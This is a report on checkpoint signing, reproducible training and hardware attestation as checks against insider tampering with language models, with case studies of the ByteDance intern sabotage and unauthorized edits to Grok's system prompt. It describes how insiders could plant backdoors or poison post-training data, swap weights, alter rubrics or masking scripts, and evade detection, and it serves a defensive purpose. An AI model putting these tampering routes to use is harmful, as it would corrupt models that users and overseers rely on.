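# Reproducible training runs and checkpoint integrity as checks against insider tampering

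## What a verified training run would have to show

A large language model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who can change the training data, the training code or the files themselves can change how the model behaves, and nobody can yet reliably find such a change by inspecting the weights afterwards. An employee with the right access could therefore make a widely used model favour one company's products, push a political line, or write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears.

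Checkpoint integrity means being able to show that a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training, is bit-for-bit identical to the one that somebody approved. Reproducible training means recording a run so completely that another party can repeat all or part of it and arrive at the same weights. Both defences concern where a model came from and don't rely on questioning it. Developers question models in pre-release tests, but a well-hidden backdoor (a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears) can pass those tests.

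### From base checkpoint to deployed model

Two technical reports show how long the path to a finished model has become. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe an open recipe from Amazon for turning a public base model into an assistant. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Between them they contain six stages:

1. Pretraining. The developer trains a fresh network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, 33 trillion tokens for the larger DeepSeek model. The result is the base checkpoint.
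2. Supervised fine-tuning. Training continues on worked examples of good answers. Rufus-Air uses 9.01 million of them.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model generates rollouts, which are answers or whole sequences of actions. A program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Rufus-Air goes through seven further stages after fine-tuning, each starting from the checkpoint that the previous one produced.
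4. Merging. DeepSeek trains separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trains one final model to imitate more than ten of them. The technique's name is distillation.
5. Conversion. To make the model cheaper to run, the developer rounds weights to fewer bits. DeepSeek rounds its bulkiest group of weights to four bits each.
6. Serving. Machines load the converted files, and the operator puts standing instructions, the system prompt, ahead of each conversation.

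Stages 2 to 4 make up post-training. An insider could act at nearly every point on the list.

The obvious way for an insider to tamper with a training run is to add or alter data. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks attacks on post-training data may succeed more often than attacks on pretraining data, because an insider can study the company's filters and write examples that pass them.

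Changes to code are harder to notice. In Rufus-Air's fine-tuning, only 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens count towards the training loss, and a mask on each message marks which ones. An edit to the masking script would change what the model learns without changing any data file. In reinforcement learning, either code or a judge model with a written rubric scores the rollouts. A sentence added to the rubric could reward a new behavior across thousands of rollouts.

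An insider can also tamper with the weights directly, without changing the data or code. After each training stage, a checkpoint sits in storage until the next, and someone with write access could replace it with one trained elsewhere. Distillation adds more targets, since a specialist model that has been tampered with could pass its behavior to the final model. Banerjee points out that swapping the weights on the serving machines bypasses all protection of the training data. An insider could even change the system prompt, which requires no training.

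### Four claims in a chain

Somebody who wants to rule all this out has to establish four things:

1. The served weights are the signed checkpoint.
2. The declared code and data produced it.
3. The right people approved that code and data.
4. The approved inputs are harmless.

Suppose an engineer writes two hundred conversations that teach a model to play down one company's faults. How she gets them into training determines which claim fails.

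She might train a private copy on them and load it onto the serving machines. Claim 1 would then be false, but the swap would be easy to detect by comparing a fingerprint of the served file with the one the company signed. Because conversion to four bits is a legitimate reason for the served file to differ from the checkpoint that came out of training, the company has to record the conversion and sign its result as well. It also has to sign the system prompt separately, because the prompt is not part of the weights.

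She might instead slip the conversations into the training folder after the company has declared its data. The company then signs and serves the resulting checkpoint in good faith, so claim 1 holds but claim 2 is false. The most direct evidence is replay, which means re-running recorded training steps to see whether they give the recorded weights. Another kind is attestation, a signed statement, usually rooted in hardware, of which software ran on which inputs. Attestation takes much less computation than replay, but the auditor has to trust the hardware. A simple fingerprint check does not work during a run because the weights change at every step and, as *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) notes, there is no stable reference to check against.

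If she adds the conversations openly, through the normal tools, and nobody else looks at them, the declared data did produce the model. Replay will confirm this by reproducing her tampered model bit for bit. Claim 3 fails because approval is missing. The evidence for claim 3 is signatures from named people on the exact version of the code and data, in a record she cannot rewrite.

Finally, she might get a busy colleague to approve the change. The first three claims would then all be true, but the model would still be compromised. Evidence for claim 4 can only come from reading the data, filtering it and testing the model's behaviour, not from cryptography.

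### The tools in miniature

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The entry *Hash function* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also requires that it be infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. A one-terabyte checkpoint also gives 64 characters, and flipping a single bit in it gives a different 64.

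A Merkle tree does this for many files at once. With eight data files, the first step is to hash each one. Neighbouring hashes are then joined in pairs and each pair is hashed, which leaves four hashes. Repeating this step gives two hashes, then a single one called the root. If somebody alters file 6, its own hash changes, and so do the hash of the pair 5–6, the hash covering files 5 to 8, and the root. The other eleven of the fifteen hashes stay the same, so an auditor who kept the old tree can trace the change from the root to file 6 in three steps without opening the other seven files.

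The tree can also show that a single file belongs under a known root. For file 6, a company gives the auditor the file and three hashes (for file 5, for the pair 7–8 and for files 1 to 4), and the auditor recomputes the root. The same proof for one of Rufus-Air's nine million fine-tuning examples would need at most 24 hashes.

Alice has two linked keys for digital signatures, a private one that she keeps and a public one that she gives out. She uses the private key to compute a signature over the root, and Bob uses the public key to check it. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the root. If it succeeds, Bob knows that someone with Alice's private key signed this exact value, but not whether Alice looked at the data first or whether a colleague borrowed her key.

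An append-only log is a list that people can add to but cannot rewrite without detection. Suppose a log holds three approvals on Monday, stored in a Merkle tree, and an auditor writes down the root hash. On Tuesday it holds four. The auditor asks for a consistency proof, a handful of hashes that tie Monday's root to Tuesday's. If someone edited the second approval overnight, the operator cannot produce one. This depends on outsiders keeping the old roots. Without them, an operator could recompute the whole tree around the altered entry, as *Verifiable data structures* explains. That document comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe two limits that matter if the insider runs the log. Logs do not prevent a bad certificate, though they let the people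 concerned notice it, and a dishonest operator can show different versions to different readers.

A commitment is a published hash that fixes a piece of data in advance without revealing it. A lab might publish the root hash of its post-training data in March and show the data itself to an auditor in June. If the hashes match, the lab has not changed the data since March, and the public has seen only the 64-character hash. If the data is short and guessable, such as a four-digit number, an outsider could hash all ten thousand possibilities to find it, so the lab adds a long random string before hashing. A commitment does not show that the lab trained on the data, which falls under claim 2.

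Anyone replaying a training run needs its random seed, the starting number from which the computer calculates "random" choices such as the order of the examples. If seed 7 puts eight files in the order 3, 8, 1, 6, 2, 7, 5, 4, the same program will give that order every time it starts from 7. A careful auditor would also want a commitment to the seed before the run, since an insider who is free to try thousands of seeds could in principle keep whichever one suits their purpose.

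An optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors on a batch of data into changes to the weights. Most optimizers also keep some memory of recent batches, called the optimizer state. Suppose one weight is 1.00 and the current batch gives a correction of 0.2. The rule is to take nine-tenths of the stored value, add the correction, and subtract a tenth of the sum from the weight. With a stored value of 1.0, the new weight is 1.00 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.89. With a stored value of 0, the same starting weight and data give 0.98. For this reason, the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used training library, instructs users to save the optimizer state along with the weights to resume a run.

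One training step is then a calculation with a known list of ingredients:

(new weights, new optimizer state) = step(old weights, old optimizer state, batch, seed)

for a given version of the code on a given kind of machine. A run is a long series of these. An auditor who has the ingredients of step 5,000 can replay that step without repeating the 4,999 before it, although the result tells her nothing about whether the weights she started from were honest.

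### Where the idea comes from

Programmers met this problem long before anyone trained a language model. A compiler turns the source code they write into the binary file that computers run, and most users receive only the binary. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, argued that no amount of reading source code protects people from a program that somebody else built, because a doctored compiler can add code that the source does not contain. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) cites this argument alongside the SolarWinds attack, which was discovered in December 2020. Attackers had added malicious code to a SolarWinds product during compilation, so reviewing the source code would not have caught it. The attack caused a severe data breach across several branches of the US government.

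The remedy is to let independent parties repeat the compilation. Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the output bit for bit. In Lamb and Zacchiroli's example, Alice signs a statement that building source X in environment Y gave her a package with hash K, and Bob compares K with the hash of the file he downloaded. If enough people publish such statements independently, a saboteur has to corrupt about half of them as well as the official builder.

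Making software builds reproducible took years of work, even though most programs compile on one ordinary computer. Builds differed because tools stamped the current date into their output or processed files in whatever order the disk returned them. The Reproducible Builds project set out in 2014 to remove such differences from Debian, a large Linux distribution. Its test system builds each package twice, with the second machine's clock set 18 months ahead and more than thirty other things varied. Reproducible Builds now counts 35,675 packages of Debian's next release, or 95.2 per cent, as passing this test on standard PC processors. In May 2026, twelve years after the project began, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software now blocks new packages from the next release if they cannot be reproduced, though maintainers may ask for exceptions.

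Gevers also separates the stress test from a second service, which rebuilds what Debian ships in the environment that Debian recorded. He writes that this second service is the one that matters to users, though some people call it the easy version. Training has a similar distinction. A run is deterministic if repeating it on the same hardware and software gives bit-identical results, and bitwise reproducible if different hardware gives them as well. Determinism is the weaker property, but it will often be enough to catch an insider, provided the auditor can use the same kind of machine.

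### What carries over to training, and what does not

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, applies the scheme to AI almost item by item. The developer declares the exact data, the code that prepares it, the training settings, the initial weights or the seed behind them, the optimizer state at each checkpoint, and the software and hardware. Third parties re-run the training and publish the hash of the result. The scheme's main limit also applies to AI, because a faithful rebuild of malicious source code is still malicious. Lamb and Zacchiroli acknowledge that confidence in the source comes from auditing it or, more likely, from trusting its developers. Claims 3 and 4 cover the same problem for training runs.

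Three things do not carry over from software builds to training runs, and the most obvious is cost. Debian can afford to build every package twice. Chang and colleagues used 512 GPUs for the fine-tuning stage alone of a project that was small compared with training a frontier model. Pretraining the larger DeepSeek model took roughly a thousand times as much computation as that stage, based on multiplying the number of tokens by the weights active for each token. Hatta concludes that demanding a full rebuild of a trillion-parameter model from most actors makes little sense at 2026 prices, and suggests that outsiders rebuild samples of the run instead.

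The second obstacle is numerical nondeterminism. Differences between software builds come mostly from things like clocks and file order, which engineers can remove one by one. Training consists of rounded arithmetic on thousands of parallel processors, and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that results may differ between CPU and GPU even with identical seeds, and offers no guarantee of reproducibility across releases or platforms. This weakens the test, because a mismatch between two training runs may come from sabotage or from rounding, whereas a mismatch between two builds of a reproducible package shows that something is wrong. An insider who tampered with a run could always blame the mismatch on rounding.

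The third is the data, which nobody reads the way people read source code. Rufus-Air's 44.5 billion fine-tuning tokens would take one person over a thousand years to read at 250 words a minute in normal working hours. Spot checks are a poor substitute, because 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite. Other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, also generated much of Rufus-Air's data, so a full account of its origins would have to cover their training too.

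Automatic filters help, but they can miss many examples even when the searcher already has the text to look for. Chang and colleagues searched their data for leaked questions from mathematics and knowledge benchmarks. An exhaustive search for matching eight-word phrases found 26 leaks, and a second search, by similarity of meaning and then by hand, found 42 more. An auditor looking for an insider's two hundred conversations would not have the text to start from.

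## Two insider incidents: ByteDance in 2024 and xAI in 2025

Insiders have already interfered with training and deployment at two AI companies. In 2024 an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, disrupted his colleagues' training jobs. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed employees for two changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

### The ByteDance intern

Rumours of sabotage at ByteDance spread on WeChat on 18 October 2024. The next day, the company confirmed that it had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance denied that he had affected its online services or any commercial project. It also said the rumoured damage of more than 8,000 GPUs and millions of dollars was exaggerated (TechNode, 2024).

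According to an internal notice of 5 November, the intern had attacked a research project's training jobs in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. Later that month ByteDance sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing district court. It sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode reported. Insurance Journal (2024) described the target as training infrastructure for large language models, but the projects that Tian's former colleagues have since named generate images and video.

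The court gave ByteDance much less than it wanted. ifeng Tech's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on the ruling, puts the award at 500,000 yuan for breach of contract plus the loss of all Tian's wages. Tian says 500,000 yuan equals his three years of intern pay plus the company's legal costs, so the two penalties may be the same money. The court rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to a second ifeng article, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still open in mid-October 2026.

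What Tian did is still disputed. He gave his account on a podcast on 12 October 2026. Less than 13 hours later, a long statement appeared online with the names of five former colleagues who vouched for it, as Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) describes. TMTPost's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compares the podcast and the statement with ByteDance's notices.

| | Tian | ByteDance | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
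| Period | About ten days | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 |
| Action | Stopped jobs, about five times | Wrote and altered code to attack training jobs | Altered shared training software and the weights of an input model |
| Target | One other intern | A research project | Two projects, LlamaGen (images) and Goku (video) |
| Motive | The other intern was stopping colleagues' jobs | Unhappy with the allocation of resources | His own project was short of computing power |

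All three agree that he interfered with somebody's training jobs. The colleagues saw the damage most closely, since Goku's and LlamaGen's lead authors are among them, but they are also the injured party. Their account is at least not new. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, a report posted in December 2024 after Tian won a prize at a leading AI conference, had already alleged five months of sabotage against at least two projects. ByteDance had not responded to the new allegations when ifeng Tech went to press.

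The colleagues describe the discovery as luck. On the morning of 30 July 2024, someone troubleshooting a failed run noticed odd code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, the training library. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used that machine. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day. On 31 July, another colleague found suspicious scripts in Tian's personal folder. ByteDance's security staff then questioned him, and the company dismissed him in August.

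By then, according to the statement, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle had spent a month or two monitoring Goku's runs around the clock. Tian attended the troubleshooting meetings and was in the group chat where people discussed possible causes. The colleagues allege that he adjusted his code to evade their investigation.

Large training runs break so often that it's easy to see why nobody suspected sabotage. Huxiu cites Meta's figures for Llama 3: 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate, a thousand GPUs would have one about every two days. Tian's own project had over a thousand GPUs and Goku started with roughly as many, so Goku's early failures, one every day or two, looked normal. Later, when the runs could not last three hours, the team knew something was wrong, but they were still looking for a bug.

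### Which records would have caught it

In Tian's version of events, none of the four claims failed, because the declared code and data did produce every checkpoint saved before a job was stopped. The team needed a log of who stopped which job, stored where interns could not edit it. Anyone who checked that log would have learned who was stopping the jobs the same day.

ByteDance mentioned altered code in its notice. If Tian altered the code that the jobs ran, claim 2 was false, because the jobs did not run the code the team had declared. The remedy is to keep a list of hashes for every file in the training software and compare it with the machine's files each time a job starts. PyTorch is public, so a clean copy was always available. The first job to start after the change would have failed the comparison. Instead, the team took up to two months to discover the tampering by ByteDance's dates,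 or nearly five months by the colleagues' dates.

The colleagues also say that Tian disguised the altered files so that they looked untouched in a folder listing. That would fool a colleague who checked the files' dates, but it wouldn't change the result of a hash comparison. A bigger worry is that someone with administrator rights on a machine can tamper with the program that compares the hashes. The check has to run somewhere that person can't reach, which is one reason for the hardware-backed attestation in the next section.

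Replay could also have shortened the search. One of the alleged changes removed the fixed random seed that set the order of the training data, so nobody could repeat a run. Two replays of the same step on the affected machine would therefore have given different results, while two on a clean machine would have matched. That difference could have led engineers to check the machine's software instead of the model. This only works if the team's runs normally repeat exactly.

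Another allegation concerns the LlamaGen team's copy of T5, a public language model from Google that they used to turn users' text into numbers. For a time their training kept going badly, and the trouble stopped when one of them downloaded a fresh copy of T5's weights. Nobody found out why at the time. The former colleagues now say that Tian had altered the team's copy. Comparing its hash with that of the public file would have taken minutes and would have shown in March 2024, four months before the discovery in July, that the file had changed. Labs need to record the hash of everything that enters a run, including models they download and assume to be sound.

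The last allegation falls under claim 1. Tian led the work to extend an image generator called VAR, and colleagues tested his progress every day through a demo on an internal chat server. They say that after he left, they found the demo had been running PixArt, an open model, and that the real VAR model was in poor shape. They also say the demo silently added the word "City" to every request, which would make it harder to match its pictures with PixArt's. Testers had wondered why buildings kept appearing in the background. If VAR's training jobs had signed each checkpoint, and the demo server had checked the signature before loading a model, the server would have rejected PixArt on the first day. Tian had not responded to this allegation when ifeng Tech published it.

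ByteDance says no commercial project was involved, and the sabotage it describes was meant to make training fail, so none of this amounts to a backdoor in a product. People eventually notice when training fails, but an insider who wanted a model to train well and then misbehave when triggered would have caused no crashes for the team to investigate.

### Two changes to Grok's prompt

xAI's incidents involved no training at all. In February 2025 users found a new line in Grok's system prompt. It told Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could see it because xAI left the prompt open to them. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", Fortune (2025) reported. xAI removed the line once people pointed it out.

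Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. It is unclear from his remarks whether claim 3 or claim 4 failed. If no reviewer looked at the line, claim 3 failed, and a record of approvals would have lacked the reviewer's signature. If a reviewer approved the line without taking it in, the record would have been complete, so claim 3 would have formally held and the failure would fall under claim 4.

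The second change came at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. For several hours that day, Grok answered unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network, with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. On the night of 15 May, xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy.

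xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review every change, as IT-Online reported. It also promised constant monitoring and new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which implies that until then they could. It did not say what had happened to the people responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

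xAI must have had some history of prompt changes to give the exact time in its statement, but apparently nobody was watching that history at 3:15 a.m. The company mostly lacked a person or program to act on the record. An automatic alarm for any prompt without a valid approval would have gone off within seconds.

Outsiders have only xAI's word that the change was unauthorized. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recalls earlier questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants had meddled with Grok's answers for political reasons. An outside auditor with a copy of the approval log could tell whether a rogue employee made the change or management ordered it. The log would also protect employees, since a company could not easily blame one of them for a change an executive had signed.

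Publishing prompts on GitHub lets outsiders read and object to the text xAI says it uses, but it can't show that the servers run the same text or explain a particular answer. Around the same time, Grok also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not made clear whether the 14 May change was the cause. If the servers had stored a hash of the current prompt with each answer, xAI could at least have said whether the altered prompt was in place when Grok gave its answer about the Holocaust.

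In July 2025 xAI changed the prompt again, this time as a company decision. The new instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and users accused it of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). No integrity check would flag that change, because the people in charge of the prompt had chosen it. The dispute was about whether they had chosen well, which is a question for claim 4.

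### What a weight hash leaves out

According to xAI, an auditor who hashed Grok's weights on 14 May would have found nothing wrong. Claim 1, read strictly, was true all day, even though users were getting a chatbot that the company says it had not approved.

A deployed model's behaviour depends on its prompt, any adapters and the serving code as well as its weights. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that the server combines with the main model to suit it to a task. It can change behaviour much as further training would, while the main file still matches its hash. The serving code assembles the text that goes into the model, chooses each word from the model's probabilities and may filter or rewrite the answer. If the colleagues are right, the extra "City" in the VAR demo was a change to serving code, and it would have gone unnoticed even if the weights had been genuine.

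So a company that signs its weights (the subject of the next section) should sign a list of hashes that covers the weights, adapters, prompt and serving code. Servers would check their files against the list at startup and whenever one of the files changes. Someone who edited one sentence of the prompt at 3.15 a.m. would then need a newly signed list before any server accepted the edit.

Prompts are awkward to treat this way because part of the text, such as today's date or the post a user is asking about, changes with each conversation. The company can hash the fixed template and the code that fills it in, but it can only log the rest. Staff also edit prompts in a hurry. According to Babuschkin, the employee behind the February change had seen negative posts on X and thought the new line would help. To allow such quick fixes, a company could let one person make a change that expires after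 a few hours unless a second person signs it.

Both Grok changes were easy to spot. Users could read the first in the prompt, and the second made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations. A line that affected only a few topics, in a prompt that outsiders couldn't read, might have lasted for months, and a mismatch with the signed list might have been the first evidence of it.

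## Signing weights and attesting the pipeline that made them

On 4 April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing library, free software for making signed lists of hashes for model files. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced it in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* as a tool for models of any format and size. That June, the project published its signature format as a standard, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an alliance of technology companies, recommends the format in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

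A signature identifies who vouched for a file but doesn't show how the file was made. Two prototypes, Intel's Atlas and Mithril Security's AICert, use security hardware to produce evidence about the training.

### How to sign a checkpoint

Take a one-terabyte checkpoint stored as 200 files, or shards, of 5 GB each. Signing and checking it takes five steps:

1. Hash each file. The library cuts a large file into chunks of 1 GB, hashes the chunks in parallel, joins the hashes and hashes the result. Each shard has five chunks, so the checkpoint gives 1,000 chunk hashes and then 200 file hashes.
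2. Build a manifest. This is a list of every file's path and hash, including small files such as the model's configuration. The library writes it in a fixed layout, so the same files always give the same text. At roughly 100 characters a line, the manifest for this checkpoint takes up about 20 KB.
3. Sign the manifest. By default the library uses Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. The training job logs in under its own account, creates a fresh pair of keys and gets a certificate that ties the public key to the account for about ten minutes. It signs and never uses the private key again, so an insider has no long-lived key to steal. Companies can also use ordinary keys.
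4. Log the signature. The job sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's append-only log, and gets back a proof that the log contains the entry.
5. Verify on loading. The server checks that the signer is one its policy allows, checks the signature, hashes the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. It refuses to load the model if any hash differs.

If an insider changes one weight in shard 137, the hash of the chunk containing it changes, and so does the hash of the shard. The other 199 shards still match, so the server can report which file is wrong. Signing the whole manifest once is also safer than signing the 200 shards separately, because with separate signatures an insider could combine validly signed shards from two versions of the model.

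In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) timed the first step on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory.

| Files | Size (GB) | Time to hash (seconds) | GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 48 | 1.7 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 | 167 | 1.6 |
| Test file | 1,000 | 800 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 | 1,941 | 1.2 |

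Speed falls sharply between the first two rows because Gemma's files fit in the machine's memory, while the larger models have to be read from disk. Disk speed limits hashing for those models, so a faster hash function would hardly help. Hashing the terabyte file took a little over 13 minutes, compared with 69 minutes to save it. Signing and logging added about 0.6 seconds for the largest model, and checking a signature took about 0.006 seconds on top of the hashing. These times are short enough that a lab could sign every checkpoint it keeps.

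Serving is more demanding because a company may load the same model on hundreds of machines, several times a day. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites the ByteDance intern as a reason to check a model before every use, and moves the hashing to the GPU to make this practical. It reports speedups over a CPU of up to 269 times with the SHA-3 hash function, but between 1.1 and 30 times with the more common SHA-256. The CPU program used for comparison also hashed each model as a single stream, without the parallel chunks that the OpenSSF library uses, so the advantage over that library is probably smaller. A better argument for the method is that the GPU hashes the copy of the weights it is about to use.

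### Who signs, and what a signature proves

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google has tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. The prototype, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), signs a model under the uploader's identity during the upload. Adoption elsewhere is low. Hugging Face, a popular model hub, offers an older kind of signature that requires publishers to manage their own keys, and Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2 per cent of its models carry one.

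These signatures protect people who download models. A company that serves its own model over the internet would both sign the files and check them, and its users would learn of a mismatch only if the company told them. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes internal plans of this kind at Google, which was starting to bind each model to the account of the program that trained it, so that an insider could not overwrite the weights without detection.

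The check in step 5 would reject a private copy trained on the engineer's two hundred conversations, so signing handles claim 1 well. But if the company signs models only on release, she can swap the file before then and the company will sign her version. For this reason, CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Gan and Ghodsi's software can hash and sign a checkpoint while it is still in GPU memory, before the job writes it to a disk that she could reach.

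An insider might have permission to sign models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the public log as protection against a rogue insider who releases models in the company's name. But as with website certificates, the log can't prevent her from signing, and somebody at the company has to notice the unplanned entry. If the policy accepts only signatures from the training job's account, she has to take over the job, which is harder than signing under her own name.

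Signing does much less for claim 2. In its launch post for version 1.0, Google makes the guarantee conditional on uncompromised training infrastructure, so the guarantee does not cover data that the engineer slips into the training folder.

CoSAI's guidance allows for signed statements about how a model was made, of the form "model X came from process P with inputs I, according to A". Such a statement can be false and still have a valid signature. CoSAI responds that people who catch A in a false claim can stop trusting A. This gives a company that publishes models every month a reason to be honest, but an insider may need only one false statement to go undetected.

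A signature doesn't support claims 3 and 4 either. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that it gives users no information about how a model was made or what it does.

### Why each conversion needs its own record

Most models go through several changes of bytes between training and serving, and every one of them changes the hash.

Format conversion is the most innocent reason for a file's hash to change. A program might copy every weight from a PyTorch file into a safer format without altering any values. The model behaves identically, but the hash is completely different because the numbers are laid out differently in the new file.

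Quantization, the rounding of weights to fewer bits, changes the numbers. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.4137 and 0.3861 both become 0.4. Many different checkpoints could round to the same file, and nobody can work out from the rounded file alone which checkpoint it came from. Merging has a similar effect. Averaging a weight of 0.3 in one model with 0.5 in another also gives 0.4, and the merged file's hash matches neither parent's.

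Each conversion of a checkpoint needs a signed record containing the settings and the hashes of every input file, the conversion program and the output. Suppose a lab averages checkpoints A and B into C and then rounds C's weights to make D. A server holding D looks up the record whose output is D, finds C as the input, and looks up C's record to find A and B. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and places it at the second of three maturity levels. At the first level, a company signs each model as an isolated file. At the third, it adds structured information about the training, which software can check against the company's rules.

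An insider can falsify these records too. The engineer could round a model she has tampered with and sign a record that names C as the input, and every signature in the chain would still be valid. An auditor can check for this by running the recorded program on C and comparing the output's hash with D's, which takes little compute compared with training. The check requires the program to be deterministic, and if the program uses sample data to choose how to round, the record has to include that data.

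The number of records grows quickly. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that a typical production service may have to verify dozens of model variants a day. A valid adapter on the wrong base model is still an unapproved combination, so someone also has to sign the adapter and base model as a pair.

If a team fine-tunes only the last few layers of a model, hashing each layer separately lets an auditor confirm that the frozen layers are unchanged and then concentrate on the others. Gan and Ghodsi's software offers this option, and the list of hashes came to less than 300 KB even for a model with 932 layers. Separate hashes do not help when training updates every layer.

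### Atlas: records from inside protected hardware

*Atlas*, a 2025 paper by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel Labs, tries to replace signed claims about training with evidence from a chip. Its prototype relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where the machine's operator cannot read or alter the memory of running programs. Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software being loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to Intel. An auditor can then check which software started without trusting whoever runs the computer.

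A program called the attestation client sits next to the training job and follows it from start to finish:

1. The job asks for an input, such as a dataset or a base checkpoint. The client hashes it and asks a verification service whether it is the expected file.
2. The service checks the signatures, compares the hash with a known good value from the log, and follows the input's history back through earlier records.
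3. The job runs inside the protected virtual machine while the client records the settings and changes of state.
4. At the end the client hashes the outputs. It signs a record of the inputs, outputs and software with a key that the protected hardware generated.
5. The record goes into a modified version of Rekor. It includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to its data.

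The main test took BERT, a small language model, from a pretrained checkpoint through fine-tuning to deployment. The added work, mostly writing the records, lengthened training by less than 8 per cent. At that rate, a ten-day run would take up to 19 hours longer. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut verification delays by up to half. A second test, with models that rank search results, gave similar figures.

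Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary, and they are weak evidence about a frontier run. BERT has 109 million weights by Gan and Ghodsi's count, and Llama 3.1 405B has almost 4,000 times as many. Atlas also protects the processor better than the GPU, where nearly all the training of large models happens. In their October 2025 follow-up, Spoczynski and Melara still listed hardware attestation for their GPU checks as a future capability. Products for serving models have since advanced, and Cohere, a model developer, documents a deployment in which both the processor and the GPU run in protected mode. Training would also require hundreds of machines to attest to each other and protect the traffic between them, which Atlas leaves to future work.

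If the prototype scaled, it would be good evidence for claim 2. The client hashes what the job reads, so if the engineer dropped a file into the training folder after the company had declared its data, the client would detect that the file is not on the list. Supporting claim 3 would still require people to sign the expected hashes before the run. For claim 4, investigators could use the record only to identify which data to read.

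The guarantee depends on the client recording every input. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that many training libraries let staff load new data or code into a job that is already running, because restarting a long run is expensive. They compare three ways to record inputs. Logging inside the libraries that read files misses any data that arrives by another route. System-wide logs of file access are more complete, but their entries are hard to match to particular datasets. The strictest option is a sandbox that blocks everything outside a declared list, and it works only if the organisation makes every team use it.

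Another approach is to check the data at the last moment, on the GPU. Shuffling the examples changes an ordinary hash of the dataset, so Gan and Ghodsi hash each example separately and add up the results. With toy hashes of 17, 58 and 40, keeping only the last two digits, the total is 15 in any order. If somebody adds a fourth example with a hash of 23, the total becomes 38 and no longer matches the signed one. On a small text dataset, in batches of 32, these checks took up 5 per cent of the time spent preparing data, against 76 per cent when a CPU did the hashing.

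The total is complete only after the job has gone through the whole dataset, so it reveals an addition but does not prevent one. Because the software hashes the examples before any further processing, the total would not change if an insider edited the script that masks parts of each conversation, as in the Rufus-Air example. Detecting that edit would require a hash of the script itself.

The general weakness of attestation is that an auditor who no longer has to trust the machine's operator must instead trust Intel and the code that Intel's chip measured. If the approved training script contains a line that downloads extra examples, the chip will sign an accurate hash of that script and then run it. Somebody still has to read the code, including the libraries it depends on.

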